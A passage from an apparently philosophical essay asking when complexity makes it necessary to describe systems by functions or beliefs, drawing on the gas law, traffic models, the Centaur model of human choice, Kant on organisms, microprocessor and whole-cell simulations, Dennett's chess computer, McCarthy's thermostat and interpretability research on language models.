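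So limits on computing can give us a reason to look for higher-level descriptions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this precise by defining emergence relative to an observer's computing power. An observer who can run every step of a process needs to know only the rule, while one who cannot may have to learn more, such as which larger patterns form and how they behave. But the definition doesn't require those patterns to have functions, let alone beliefs.

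### Gases, traffic and the weather

Air in a sealed tank presents all four obstacles, but engineers predict its pressure with one short equation, the ideal gas law:

pV = nRT

Here p is pressure, V is volume, n is the amount of gas, R is a constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. If an engineer heats the tank from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by a tenth. She can predict this without attributing a function or desires to the air. The premise that no other usable description does as well is false in this case, because a coarse physical description works. The physical stance doesn't require tracking molecules, so showing that we can't track them doesn't rule it out.

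Traffic is similar. Elementary rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, with black cells as cars and white cells as empty road. A car moves forward if the space ahead is free and otherwise stays put. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarised each pair of cells by the number of cars in it and obtained a coarse rule for empty road, flowing traffic and jams. "Jam" is a higher-level term that drivers find useful, though a jam has no function.

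The weather is a harder case, because even the coarse physical description eventually fails. Forecasters use temperature, pressure, humidity and wind speed instead of molecules, but errors in these also grow, and detailed forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. If complexity alone could force us to attribute a mind to something, we would have to attribute one to the weather at that point, and we don't.

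Asking what the wind wants doesn't help us predict the weather. If we said that it wants to fill areas of low pressure, we would expect it to blow straight into them, but because the earth rotates, high-altitude winds blow mostly around them. We could add a desire to turn right in the northern hemisphere and left in the southern, but we would be getting these desires from the physics and would learn nothing new from them. We also couldn't use them to predict whether it will rain in three weeks.

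The intentional description of the weather fails because it does not meet Dennett's condition about good design. We have no reason to think that the weather is well designed for any goal, so we cannot work out what it will do by asking what it ought to do. The premise that an intentional description is reliable enough is therefore false. When no description of a system is reliable enough, its complexity is no reason to adopt an unreliable one, and it is more sensible to prepare for what we cannot predict.

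### Predicting people from statistics

An intentional description of people is clearly useful, so the doubtful premise is that nothing else we can use works as well. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents one possible rival, Centaur, a computer model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments.

The researchers started with Llama, Meta's large language model, which had learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They then trained it further on records of 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. Participants had, for example, chosen between slot machines or lotteries, or tried to remember letters. The researchers wrote out each experiment in ordinary language, including the instructions, what the participant saw and which key they pressed.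 The further training scored only Centaur's predictions of the key presses.

Binz and colleagues kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by the probability it had assigned to the choice a person made. The typical probability was about 64% for Centaur, 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training (the paper gives these as average negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58). Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the paper compared them. It also did better in an experiment with three slot machines, although its training had included none with exactly three.

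Some of the specialised models closely resemble intentional descriptions. Prospect theory, for instance, predicts which gamble someone will take from how much they value the outcomes and how heavily they weigh the probabilities. Nobody built anything like this into Centaur. So it seems we can predict the choices of people in experiments better without attributing beliefs and desires to them.

One might reply that Centaur relies on beliefs and desires indirectly. For example, the instructions for one task tell the participant to win as many points as possible from the slot machines. Llama had also learned from human writing, which is full of remarks about what people think and want.

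Experiments by Centaur's critics help to answer this, although the critics were asking whether it understands the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports tests on the four tasks where Centaur predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the researchers deleted the instructions, and when they replaced them with an instruction to always answer J. Given only the list of choices, it beat them on two. Centaur did worse without the original text, so the wording made some difference. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. For example, people may tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate.

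The critics count this against Centaur as a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe the approach as leading to a model of behaviour "sans cognition". But if the critics are right, Centaur is a more interesting test of whether we need beliefs and desires for prediction, because the more it relies on the order of key presses, the less it can be relying on what participants want.

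But predicting the next choice is only one kind of prediction. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. Halfway through, the machines swap payout rates without warning. If a player adapts, a model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, but it will miss the player's switch to the other machine.

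Centaur was better than Llama at predicting such a player's choices one at a time. (The player was a simple learning program, not a person.) But when Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play by itself, it often adapted poorly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. On a card-sorting test absent from Centaur's training data, a specialised model was better than Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them.

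This partly conflicts with what Binz and colleagues found. They had also let Centaur play by itself, on a task that measures how people explore unfamiliar options, and reported that it scored and explored much as people do. Namazova and colleagues used a version of the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when more turns remained.

An intentional description makes it easy to predict that the player will switch slot machines. She wants points and will notice that her machine has stopped paying, so she will try the other one. We can't predict from this on which turn she will switch, and Centaur may be better at predicting most of her individual key presses. Which description is better depends on whether we want to predict her next move or her response to a change.

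Whether we want to explain what people do also matters. The critique titled *Centaur* argues that successful prediction does not amount to successful explanation. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they used Centaur to find a more readable model. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model suggested that people count the favourable ratings and consult the best expert only in a tie. This strategy fitted the data much less well than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against 72.5, where lower is better. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and saw that people sometimes sided with a better expert against the majority. A revised model that weighed both considerations scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

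The revised model describes people as considering how many experts favour a product and how reliable those experts are, which is close to what we would ordinarily say about someone's reasons. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a later method in which a language model writes readable models of behaviour as short computer programs. These programs matched or outperformed both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand.

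Centaur is also not much use outside the laboratory. A woman might expect a friend on the 4:10 train because he said he would be on it and he wants to see her. She has no record of his last two hundred choices to give to a statistical model. She could ask a language model whether he will come, but she would probably have to tell it what he said and what he wants.

Still, she cannot be sure that nothing better is available, and neither can psychologists, because they can only compare the descriptions that somebody has tried. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* argues that a field can work for decades with a limited set of assumptions when others would predict better. Its example is research on risky choices, which had gone on for more than 70 years before an open competition in 2015 invited researchers to try other models. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*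 describes a later project that trained machine-learning models on a large collection of such choices. The established theories left much of the behaviour unexplained, and the project produced a new theory in which people's strategies vary with the gamble.

The argument from complexity therefore shows that attributing beliefs is necessary only for a particular aim, at a particular date, and given a particular set of alternatives. We can stop needing to attribute beliefs for one purpose and still need to for another. A psychologist may no longer need to mention what a participant wants to predict her next key press, but he probably will to persuade her to come back next week.

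## Organisms and brains

A practical need to describe a system in terms of functions or intentions ends when somebody finds a better description. Immanuel Kant claimed in the *Critique of Judgment* (1790) that nobody would ever find one for living things. He argued that human beings cannot make sense of a plant or an animal without thinking of it as if someone had made it for a purpose, and that no progress in physics would change that.

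### Kant's blade of grass

In an organism, the parts and the whole seem to depend equally on each other. Kant's example is a tree, which grows leaves that keep it alive and will die if someone strips it often enough. A watch also has parts that serve one another, but its wheels do not make other wheels, and a broken watch does not repair itself.

Kant thinks that our minds are badly suited to understanding such a thing. His argument goes roughly as follows:

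1. We can understand how a material whole comes about only by starting from its parts and working out what their forces produce together.
2. In an organism, what the parts are like and how they fit together depends on the whole.
3. The whole cannot have shaped its parts before it existed, but an idea of the whole could have.
4. When the idea of a thing brings that thing about, we call the thing a purpose.

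So we have to think of the tree as if somebody had first had the idea of it, though Kant does not conclude that anybody did. He imagines a different kind of mind, which takes in the whole at once and sees how the parts follow from it. Such a mind might find that the ordinary laws of matter are enough to explain the tree. Kant claims only that we can imagine such a mind without contradiction. He thinks this shows that our need for purposes may come from us rather than from the tree.

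Kant therefore calls the principle that organisms have purposes regulative, meaning that it is a rule for how we should inquire. A constitutive principle would tell us what organisms are like. A botanist who finds an unfamiliar structure in a leaf follows the regulative principle when she asks what it is for. The question may help her discover how the structure works, but it does not entitle her to say that anyone put it there. Kant thinks she should also look for mechanical explanations as far as she can. If she explained the leaf only by saying that some cause intended it, she would be deceiving herself "with mere words".

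He does not expect the mechanical explanations to be complete. He calls it absurd to hope that "another Newton" will explain how even a blade of grass comes about through natural laws with no intention behind them. But he thinks it would be presumptuous to say that nature contains no such explanation, since there may be one that humans are unable to grasp.

For Kant, the need to attribute purposes to organisms comes from our limits, but it differs from the practical reason for attributing functions, which depends on how much we know and how fast we can calculate. He says that no finite mind of our kind could explain a blade of grass from mechanical causes alone, "no matter how much it may surpass ours in degree", so a faster computer would not help. Kant also distinguishes this necessity from mere usefulness. He says that thinking of nature as a whole as purposive may help us discover new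 laws, but that we could manage without it.

It is not a logical necessity of the kind that applies to interlocutors either. Someone can deny that a tree has a purpose without undermining anything she is saying or asking. Kant does say that we cannot think of organisms as organised without thinking of them as intended, so a botanist who refused to think of them as intended would lose sight of what she had set out to study. This is a little closer to the logical reason, but it depends on what kind of mind the botanist has, not on her talking to anyone, so it is probably best to count it as a third kind of necessity.

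Whether there is such a necessity depends on whether parts can depend on a whole without anyone having an idea of that whole. In 1859, Charles Darwin described a way they could. Today's grass has the leaves it has partly because earlier grasses with similar leaves left more offspring. The leaves depend on whole plants, but these are earlier plants, and nobody needed to have an idea of them. The biologist Ernst Haeckel therefore called Darwin the Newton whom Kant had thought impossible.

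Natural selection works only on things that already reproduce, so it does not explain how the first organisms arose. A defender of Kant can point to this gap in our knowledge, but Kant needs a gap that no human being could ever fill. A better reply is that biologists still have to ask what leaves are for. This may be true, but Kant made the stronger claim that we must think of organisms as intentionally produced, and biologists no longer have to. His view may survive in a weaker form, that biologists need functional descriptions with or without a designer. If so, their reason could simply be the practical one.

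### A radio and a microprocessor

One way to see how much functional descriptions matter is to study a machine as a biologist would, without knowing in advance what its parts are for. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists trying to mend a broken radio. They buy a large number of identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. They then remove parts one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles to see which damage stops the music. It turns out that some radios cannot play without a long metal rod, while others cannot play without a piece of graphite. Two laboratories quarrel over which part is more important until somebody notices a switch. (The rod is the FM aerial, and the graphite belongs to the AM one.)

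Although the biologists' findings are true, they would not help repair a radio whose parts all look normal but are out of tune. An engineer could repair it using a circuit diagram, which shows what each part contributes. Lazebnik objected only to vague functional descriptions, and he wanted biologists to develop a language as exact as the engineer's diagram.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out a similar experiment on a simulated computer chip, the MOS 6502. The chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. Other researchers had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The simulation built from this work gives the state of every transistor at every moment and is accurate enough to run old video games.

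No neuroscientist has such complete data about a brain. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the usual methods of neuroscience, given such data, would reveal how the chip works. They could check the results against what computer science students learn about how chips work. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. This circuit is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

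Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours of the chip, and simulated ten seconds of each. Nobody played the games, so the chip only had to start them up.

To imitate brain damage, they disabled one transistor at a time by leaving it permanently switched on. They then checked whether the chip still produced the first picture of each game. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 1,565 made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

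Jonas and Kording point out that the transistors belong to adders and other simple circuits that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors." But Nagel defines a part's function as whatever the system could not do without it, and on that definition some of these transistors would have the function of starting Donkey Kong.

Other methods were misleading too. Neuroscientists often look for cells that respond most strongly to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording found a few transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting the brightness. When they averaged the activity in different areas of the chip, they found rhythms much like those in brain recordings. The rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed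 little about how it worked.

Some of the results were partly right. One statistical method tests whether past activity in one area helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the chip's registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Two of these matched the chip's internal clock, and one matched its switching between reading from memory and writing to it. Jonas and Kording could recognize these matches only because they had compared the six signals with 25 others whose purpose they already knew.

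Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they used fairly basic methods, and think that disabling transistors would have told them more if the chip had only been adding. Brains also differ from microprocessors in many ways. For example, one part of a brain can sometimes take over from a damaged part. So the experiment does not show that neuroscience is bound to fail, but it does show that a method can produce plausible results about a system while missing how the system works, even with complete data. Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the chip had adders, they could have searched for them.

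It is less obvious what the experiment implies about the need for functional descriptions. Jonas and Kording had an accurate simulation of the chip, so they could predict everything it would do without knowing which transistors formed an adder. But they would need to know that to redesign the chip, find a fault in it or explain it to a student.

### Simulating a whole cell

A living cell is much harder to simulate than an old microprocessor. Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues made the first fairly complete attempt in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype* (2012). They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They used more than 900 publications and databases to work out what each gene does, as far as was known, and sorted the genes into 28 processes, such as copying DNA and making proteins. For every second of the cell's life, their program calculated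 each process separately and then combined the results.

Each simulation covered one life cycle, ending when the cell divides. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, this took ten hours on a cluster of 128 processor cores, about as long as the real cell takes. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* reports that a modified version took about a day on one core.

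The model's growth rate and chemical composition agreed with measurements, though some of these measurements had been used to build it. About small molecules, 70% of the predicted concentrations were within a factor of ten of independent measurements from another bacterium, *E. coli*, and all of them were within a factor of ten of the values in an older set of data. The model also predicted things that nobody could measure, such as that proteins moving along the DNA collide more than 30,000 times in each cell cycle.

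Later models placed the molecules in three-dimensional space. In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* (2022), Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues simulated JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium with a genome that researchers had cut down to 493 genes. Simulating twenty minutes of the cell's life took eight to ten hours on a graphics processor, so they ran the spatial model for only eight cells. The spatial model predicted, for example, that about 45% of the ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins, would be at work at any one time. To cover whole life cycles, they used a model that needs less computation and leaves out where most things are in the cell.

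In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues simulated the same bacterium's entire life cycle in three dimensions, including growth and division. The Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) reports that simulating 50 cells took 15,000 GPU-hours. Each simulation ran on two GPUs for four to six days, about 55 to 80 times longer than the roughly 105 minutes a real cell takes to divide.

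According to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, the simulated cell cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real one. The model also reproduced other measurements, such as the number of ribosomes and how long the cell's messenger RNA lasts. It predicted how the cell's contents would be divided between its two daughters, and how much this would vary from one division to the next.

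Even this model does not follow individual atoms. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes how to get closer with a model that calculates the forces between particles, each representing a small group of atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* presents a recent model of this kind. The modelled cell has half the diameter of a real JCVI-syn3A cell, and so about an eighth of the volume, to make the calculations more manageable.

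### What a simulation does not replace

All the whole-cell models relied on information about what genes do. Thornburg and colleagues describe their 2022 model as a test of whether "the combined functions of the minimal cell genes" are enough to predict the cell's behaviour, although 87 of the 452 protein-coding genes had no clear function. One might conclude that a simulation cannot replace functional descriptions because nobody could build it without them.

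This argument is weaker than it looks. "Function" here often means only which chemical reaction a protein speeds up, and a chemist can describe that without saying what the protein is for or whether the reaction is good for the cell. The argument also doesn't show that people will always need to know functions to build a simulation. The people who simulated the microprocessor used photographs of its wiring and knowledge of how a single transistor behaves. They didn't need to know which transistors formed an adder. With a good enough microscope and enough computing power, biologists might one day simulate a cell in the same way.

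There is a better argument from what people do with the results. Biologists have to summarise a simulation's enormous record of molecules to learn anything from it. But many useful summaries do not mention functions. For example, if T is the time a cell takes to divide, a population that starts with N₀ cells and has enough food will grow to

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

after a time t. With T at 105 minutes, a thousand JCVI-syn3A cells will become 16,000 in seven hours. Like the gas law, this is a coarse description that does not say what anything is for. It is therefore wrong to say that only functional descriptions are tractable in biology.

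Other summaries do depend on functions. In 2022, Thornburg and colleagues ran their less computationally demanding model for 207 cells, but reported results only for the 174 they considered healthy. The other 33 ran out of a molecule needed for glycolysis, which breaks down sugar to give the cell energy. The program followed the same chemical rules equally well in all 207 cells, so to call 33 of them unhealthy, the researchers needed the idea that glycolysis is supposed to keep going.

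The researchers could have said only that glycolysis stopped, but they wanted to know how the cell works, which normally means how it works when nothing has gone wrong. Answering that requires separating the cells in which something has gone wrong from the others.

Simulations can also help biologists find new functions. Karr and colleagues simulated 3,011 cells that each lacked one gene, which is much like disabling one transistor at a time. They could make more sense of their results than Jonas and Kording because they already knew roughly which process each gene belonged to. They followed up the model's predictions in the laboratory and identified previously undetected biological functions.

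So a successful simulation can remove the need for functional descriptions when we only want to predict what a cell will do, but not when we want to know what is wrong with it or how to fix it. A doctor who tried a thousand drugs on a perfectly simulated heart would still have to decide which results counted as a cure. She could not get that standard from the simulation alone, whether it comes from valuing the patient's life, as Searle would say, or from what hearts did in the patient's ancestors, as Millikan would say.

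### Worms, flies and people

Researchers who want to simulate a brain usually start with a connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete one for the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024, the FlyWire project published one for the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presents a map of a male fly's brain and the rest of its central nervous system. The map contains about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026).

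A connectome does not show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. This was not a problem for the microprocessor, because its transistors all work in the same way. Neurons vary much more, and they do not always respond identically to the same input.

Even so, a connectome can support some predictions. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the female fly's brain using a simple rule in which each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they reach a threshold. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar in real flies and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. But the researchers already had to know which neurons detect sugar and which ones move the fly's mouthparts. Without this knowledge of function, they would have had a list of active neurons and no way to tell that it was related to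 feeding.

Several groups have connected brain models to simulated bodies. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues built an artificial neural network with the same wiring as a fly's brain and used reinforcement learning, which rewards success, to train it to control a virtual fly's movements. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of it controlling a virtual body. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes more modest claims and describes the fly as a work in progress.

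Two weeks later, as The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports, another group showed that a network based on the worm's connectome could also control a virtual fly's body. *The digital sphinx* warns about how to interpret such demonstrations. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot have evolved to control them. If deep learning can make a network with a worm's wiring move a fly's body, then the same success with a fly's wiring is weak evidence that the network works like a fly's brain.

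Many of the more recent demonstrations prove even less. After the release of the male fly's connectome, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly, and that most of these virtual flies do not really turn what they sense into movement. The one that plays Beat Saber, a game in which players hit blocks in time to music, can play only one track and makes little use of what it sees.

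Nobody yet has a lower-level description that would let us predict in general what a fly will do, let alone a person. But the argument from complexity gives us a practical reason to describe brains by what their parts are for only if we also have a functional description that is reliable enough to use, and for much of the human brain we do not. Jonas and Kording note that neuroscientists divide the brain into regions by anatomy, that specialists disagree about the divisions, and that in general nobody knows how a region's output depends on its input.

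Neuroscientists know a good deal about what happens when parts of the brain fail. For example, damage to an area at the back of the brain causes blindness, which is useful for doctors to know. But the supposed Donkey Kong transistors show that we can know what stops when a part fails without knowing what the part does. Doctors understand the heart much better, since they know what each valve does and can replace one that leaks.

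The blog post that separated practical from logical reasons was therefore right to qualify its example of brains with a "perhaps". The case for attributing beliefs and desires to a whole person is currently stronger than the case for attributing particular functions to the parts of his brain. The woman who expects her friend on the 4:10 train can decide when to leave for the station without knowing anything about his brain, and even an expert's knowledge of what its regions do would probably not help her.

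## Computer systems that are easier to predict by their goals

Neuroscientists know roughly what many regions of the human brain do, but not in detail how they do it. The programmers of a chess program, by contrast, know how every part of it works because they wrote it. Yet according to Dennett, by 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, from knowledge of how they were designed to work.

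### Dennett's chess computer

To predict one of these computers' next move from the physical stance, a woman playing against it would have to trace the electricity through the machine from the moment she enters her move until it prints a reply. Dennett thinks this would work in principle. Tiny quantum fluctuations would not spoil the prediction, because they cancel out in a digital machine. But there are far too many physical variables for anyone to follow.

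From the design stance, she would trace the program's instructions and assume that every part works. She could treat the parts as transistors, as circuits that multiply and divide, or as larger components that generate strategies and test their consequences. Using larger parts would take fewer steps, but she would still have to work through every line of play that the program considers.

Suppose the computer performs five million operations a second and thinks for 200 seconds, which makes a billion operations. If she traced one operation a second without ever sleeping, she would need

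1,000,000,000 ÷ (60 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 32 years

The designers had the same problem. They could check any single step, but not enough steps to reach the move.

To predict a chess computer, Dennett advises working out the best move, given the rules and goals of chess, and expecting the computer to make it. This assumes that the machine is working as designed and that the design is good. The best move also depends on what information the computer has. For example, if it has information that its opponent can't look four moves ahead, it may be rational for the computer to set a deeper trap than it would for a stronger player.

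We can estimate how much this helps. Suppose the computer has 35 legal moves, a typical number for the middle of a game, and she thinks that only six of them are any good. Uncertainty is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and n equally likely possibilities give log₂ n bits:

log₂ 35 ≈ 5.1 bits  
log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits

She removes about half of her uncertainty by assuming that the computer plays well. If the six moves are equally likely, she will still guess wrong five times out of six, but she only has to prepare replies to six moves instead of 35.

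Some positions are much easier. If she has just taken the computer's queen with a piece that it can capture in return, she might give that capture a 90% chance and divide the other 10% equally among the remaining 34 moves. Her uncertainty is then only about one bit:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1 ÷ 34) ≈ 0.98 bits

Tracing the program would remove all the uncertainty, but about 32 years too late.

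Dennett calls predictions of this kind "very precarious". The player may be wrong about the computer's information or goals, or there may be no single best move. The program may also have a weakness. For instance, a program that searches exactly six moves ahead may calculate that it will lose its queen on the sixth move. If giving away a pawn would delay the loss until the seventh move, the loss falls outside the search, and the program gives away the pawn for nothing. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. A player who predicts the program's move by looking for the best one will not expect this mistake, but someone who knows how far ahead the program searches might.

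A player's predictions are also limited if she is worse than the computer at finding good moves. If she could always work out what a stronger machine would do, she could play as well as it does. It is safer to assume that a stronger machine will play well, but that assumption is less useful to a weak player trying to predict its next move.

In 1971, strong human players could still beat any computer. Today's best chess programs are so much better than people that it is easier to predict the result of a game than the next move. The Elo rating system, which chess organisations use to compare players, gives the weaker player's expected score as

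1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If D is 800, the weaker player can expect about one point in a hundred games. She can be almost certain that she will lose without knowing how.

Predicting from ratings does not require attributing goals to anything, since it uses only the results of past games. But it is not much help in situations those games did not include. If the program has to start without one of its rooks, we can no longer tell from its rating how well it will do. We can still predict that it will defend its king and take an undefended queen, because we assume it is trying to win.

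The player could also predict the program's move by running a copy of the program on another computer. If the settings are the same and the program makes no random choices, the copy will give the same move. Anyone with a copy can therefore predict the program's next move without attributing goals to it. But the player would not learn from the copy why the program chose that move, and she would have to run it again to see how the program would respond if she made a different move. The rules of chess also forbid consulting a computer during a game.

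Some people might accept that a chess computer has information and goal settings but deny that it has beliefs and desires. Dennett thinks the choice of words makes no difference to the predictions. He adds that having information must mean more than storing it. An encyclopedia in a language its owner can't read does not help him decide what to do. The computer can use its information about the position to choose a move. Dennett still calls its rationality "pinched and artificial", because all it can do is play chess.

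### Thermostats and operating systems

A chess computer is complicated enough that attributing goals to it is useful. McCarthy applied the same idea to much simpler machines. He said that ascribing mental qualities to a machine is most straightforward when we know its structure, as with a thermostat, but most useful when we know very little about its structure.

McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating on when the room is one degree below the chosen temperature and off when it is one degree above. He ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on.

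He admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he ascribes them partly to provoke people who think it sloppy to talk about machines in this way. But ascribing them has the small advantage that we can use the same beliefs and goal to describe thermostats with very different mechanisms, such as a strip of metal that bends as it warms or an electronic sensor.

Ascribing beliefs can also help us find a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat falsely believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat falsely believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was faulty, but a valve had stuck, so the controller could not shut off the hot water. Considering false beliefs gave him two places to look, although a plumber would probably have checked the valve without thinking about beliefs.

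A thermostat is so simple that we could arguably ascribe almost any beliefs to it. McCarthy mentions a different set, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he is not sure which set is better. He compares the general problem to solving a coded message. We can rarely prove that a solution is the only possible one, but we almost never find two that both make sense unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message. A more complicated machine does more things that the beliefs have to fit, so fewer sets will fit them all.

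McCarthy's best example of a useful ascription is a time-sharing operating system, which lets many people use one computer as if each had it to themselves. Such systems often stay in use for years, and the people who repair them often didn't write them.

Suppose a user complains that the system will not run his program. McCarthy suggests several explanations. The system may believe that:

- the user does not want to run anything;
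- his program has just run;
- he has used up his share of the computer's resources;
- his program needs something that is unavailable.

A repairer can often test these explanations with "surprisingly little understanding" of how the system works inside. For example, she might ask the user to run a program that needs fewer resources. If she finds that the system has a false belief about the user's share, she only has to find the part of the program that records this belief and work out what went wrong there. Reading the code would not be enough, since she may not be able to observe the whole state of the system at that moment.

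A description of a computer in terms of its beliefs is less complete than other high-level descriptions. A programmer using an ordinary programming language can ignore the computer's circuits, because the program determines the result as long as the machine works. But McCarthy says that we can never predict everything people will do from the mental states we ascribe to them alone. The repairer's description is similarly incomplete. If the system believes that the user has exhausted his share, we can expect it to refuse his program, but we cannot tell how long it will take.

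McCarthy also argues that ascribing beliefs could be necessary in a world whose laws are completely known. He imagines robots that live in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which an empty cell fills if exactly three of its eight neighbours are full, and a full cell stays full only if two or three are. The robots are large patterns of cells that can compute, and they know the rule and the starting state of their world.

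A robot could simulate this world, but the simulation would run more slowly than the world itself, so it would never catch up with the present. No shortcut could work for every pattern either, because a robot could use it to predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy therefore claims, without proof, that a robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots to compete with them.

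This argument shows only that no shortcut works for every pattern. Some robots might still be easy to predict by other means, such as the kind of coarse description that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for simpler automata. Also, unlike a robot, the chess player is not part of the program she wants to predict, so she can run a copy of it on a faster machine.

### Language models from the inside

It is hard to say whether the structure of a large language model, such as the one behind Centaur, is known in McCarthy's sense. The model's behavior depends on numbers called weights, which a training process adjusts automatically until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight but can't tell from reading them what the model will say.

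Tracing a language model by hand would take even longer than tracing a chess computer. GPT-J, a fairly small model from 2021, has about six billion weights and needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce each word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, a person would need about 380 years to produce just one.

A copy of the model could do the same calculation in a fraction of a second, but it would show only how the model responds to one particular text. People often want to know something more general, such as whether the model will ever give dangerous advice about medicines, and they can't test everything a user might type. One of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program is that doing so may allow general conclusions that no finite number of simulations could give us.

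Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what AI systems do by studying what happens inside them. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they need to look for beliefs and goals, or for simpler states that play a similar role. Finding out which concepts are active is not enough, because if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying a complete proposition is not enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war.

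Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logging" system, which would list another system's most important beliefs and goals over time. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move. Such a log would help Dennett's player predict the program's moves.

The idea resembles a problem the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974 about an imaginary man called Karl. The task is to work out from all the physical facts about Karl what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis did not regard this as a practical task, since nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that we can know nearly all the relevant facts about an AI system's algorithm. Even so, he judged in 2025 that researchers had no broad and reliable method for inferring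 the system's beliefs and goals from them, and he expected the project to take decades.

Researchers have had some success in working out what neural networks represent in simple cases. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a neural network to play the board game Othello. They then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to detect from the network's internal activity whether there was a black tile on a particular square. The probe succeeded, which suggests that the network represents the state of the board.

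But activity can be correlated with the board even if the network doesn't use that activity. The researchers therefore changed the activity for one square from the pattern for a black tile to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that better fit a white tile on that square. This is better evidence that the network represents the board, because it shows that the activity affects the network's moves.

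This kind of research can improve an intentional description without replacing it. To predict the network's next move, a researcher can use probes to find out which board it represents, but she must then work out which moves are appropriate on that board. Dennett's player reasons in the same way, except that she must assume the computer has the right information about the position.

Other experiments show how describing a model by its beliefs can fail. In 2022, Meng and colleagues looked for the part of GPT-J that makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activity produced by the words "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered correctly. They then restored the original activity in one place at a time, and found that restoring certain activity in a middle layer often brought the answer back. They adjusted that layer until the model said "Rome".

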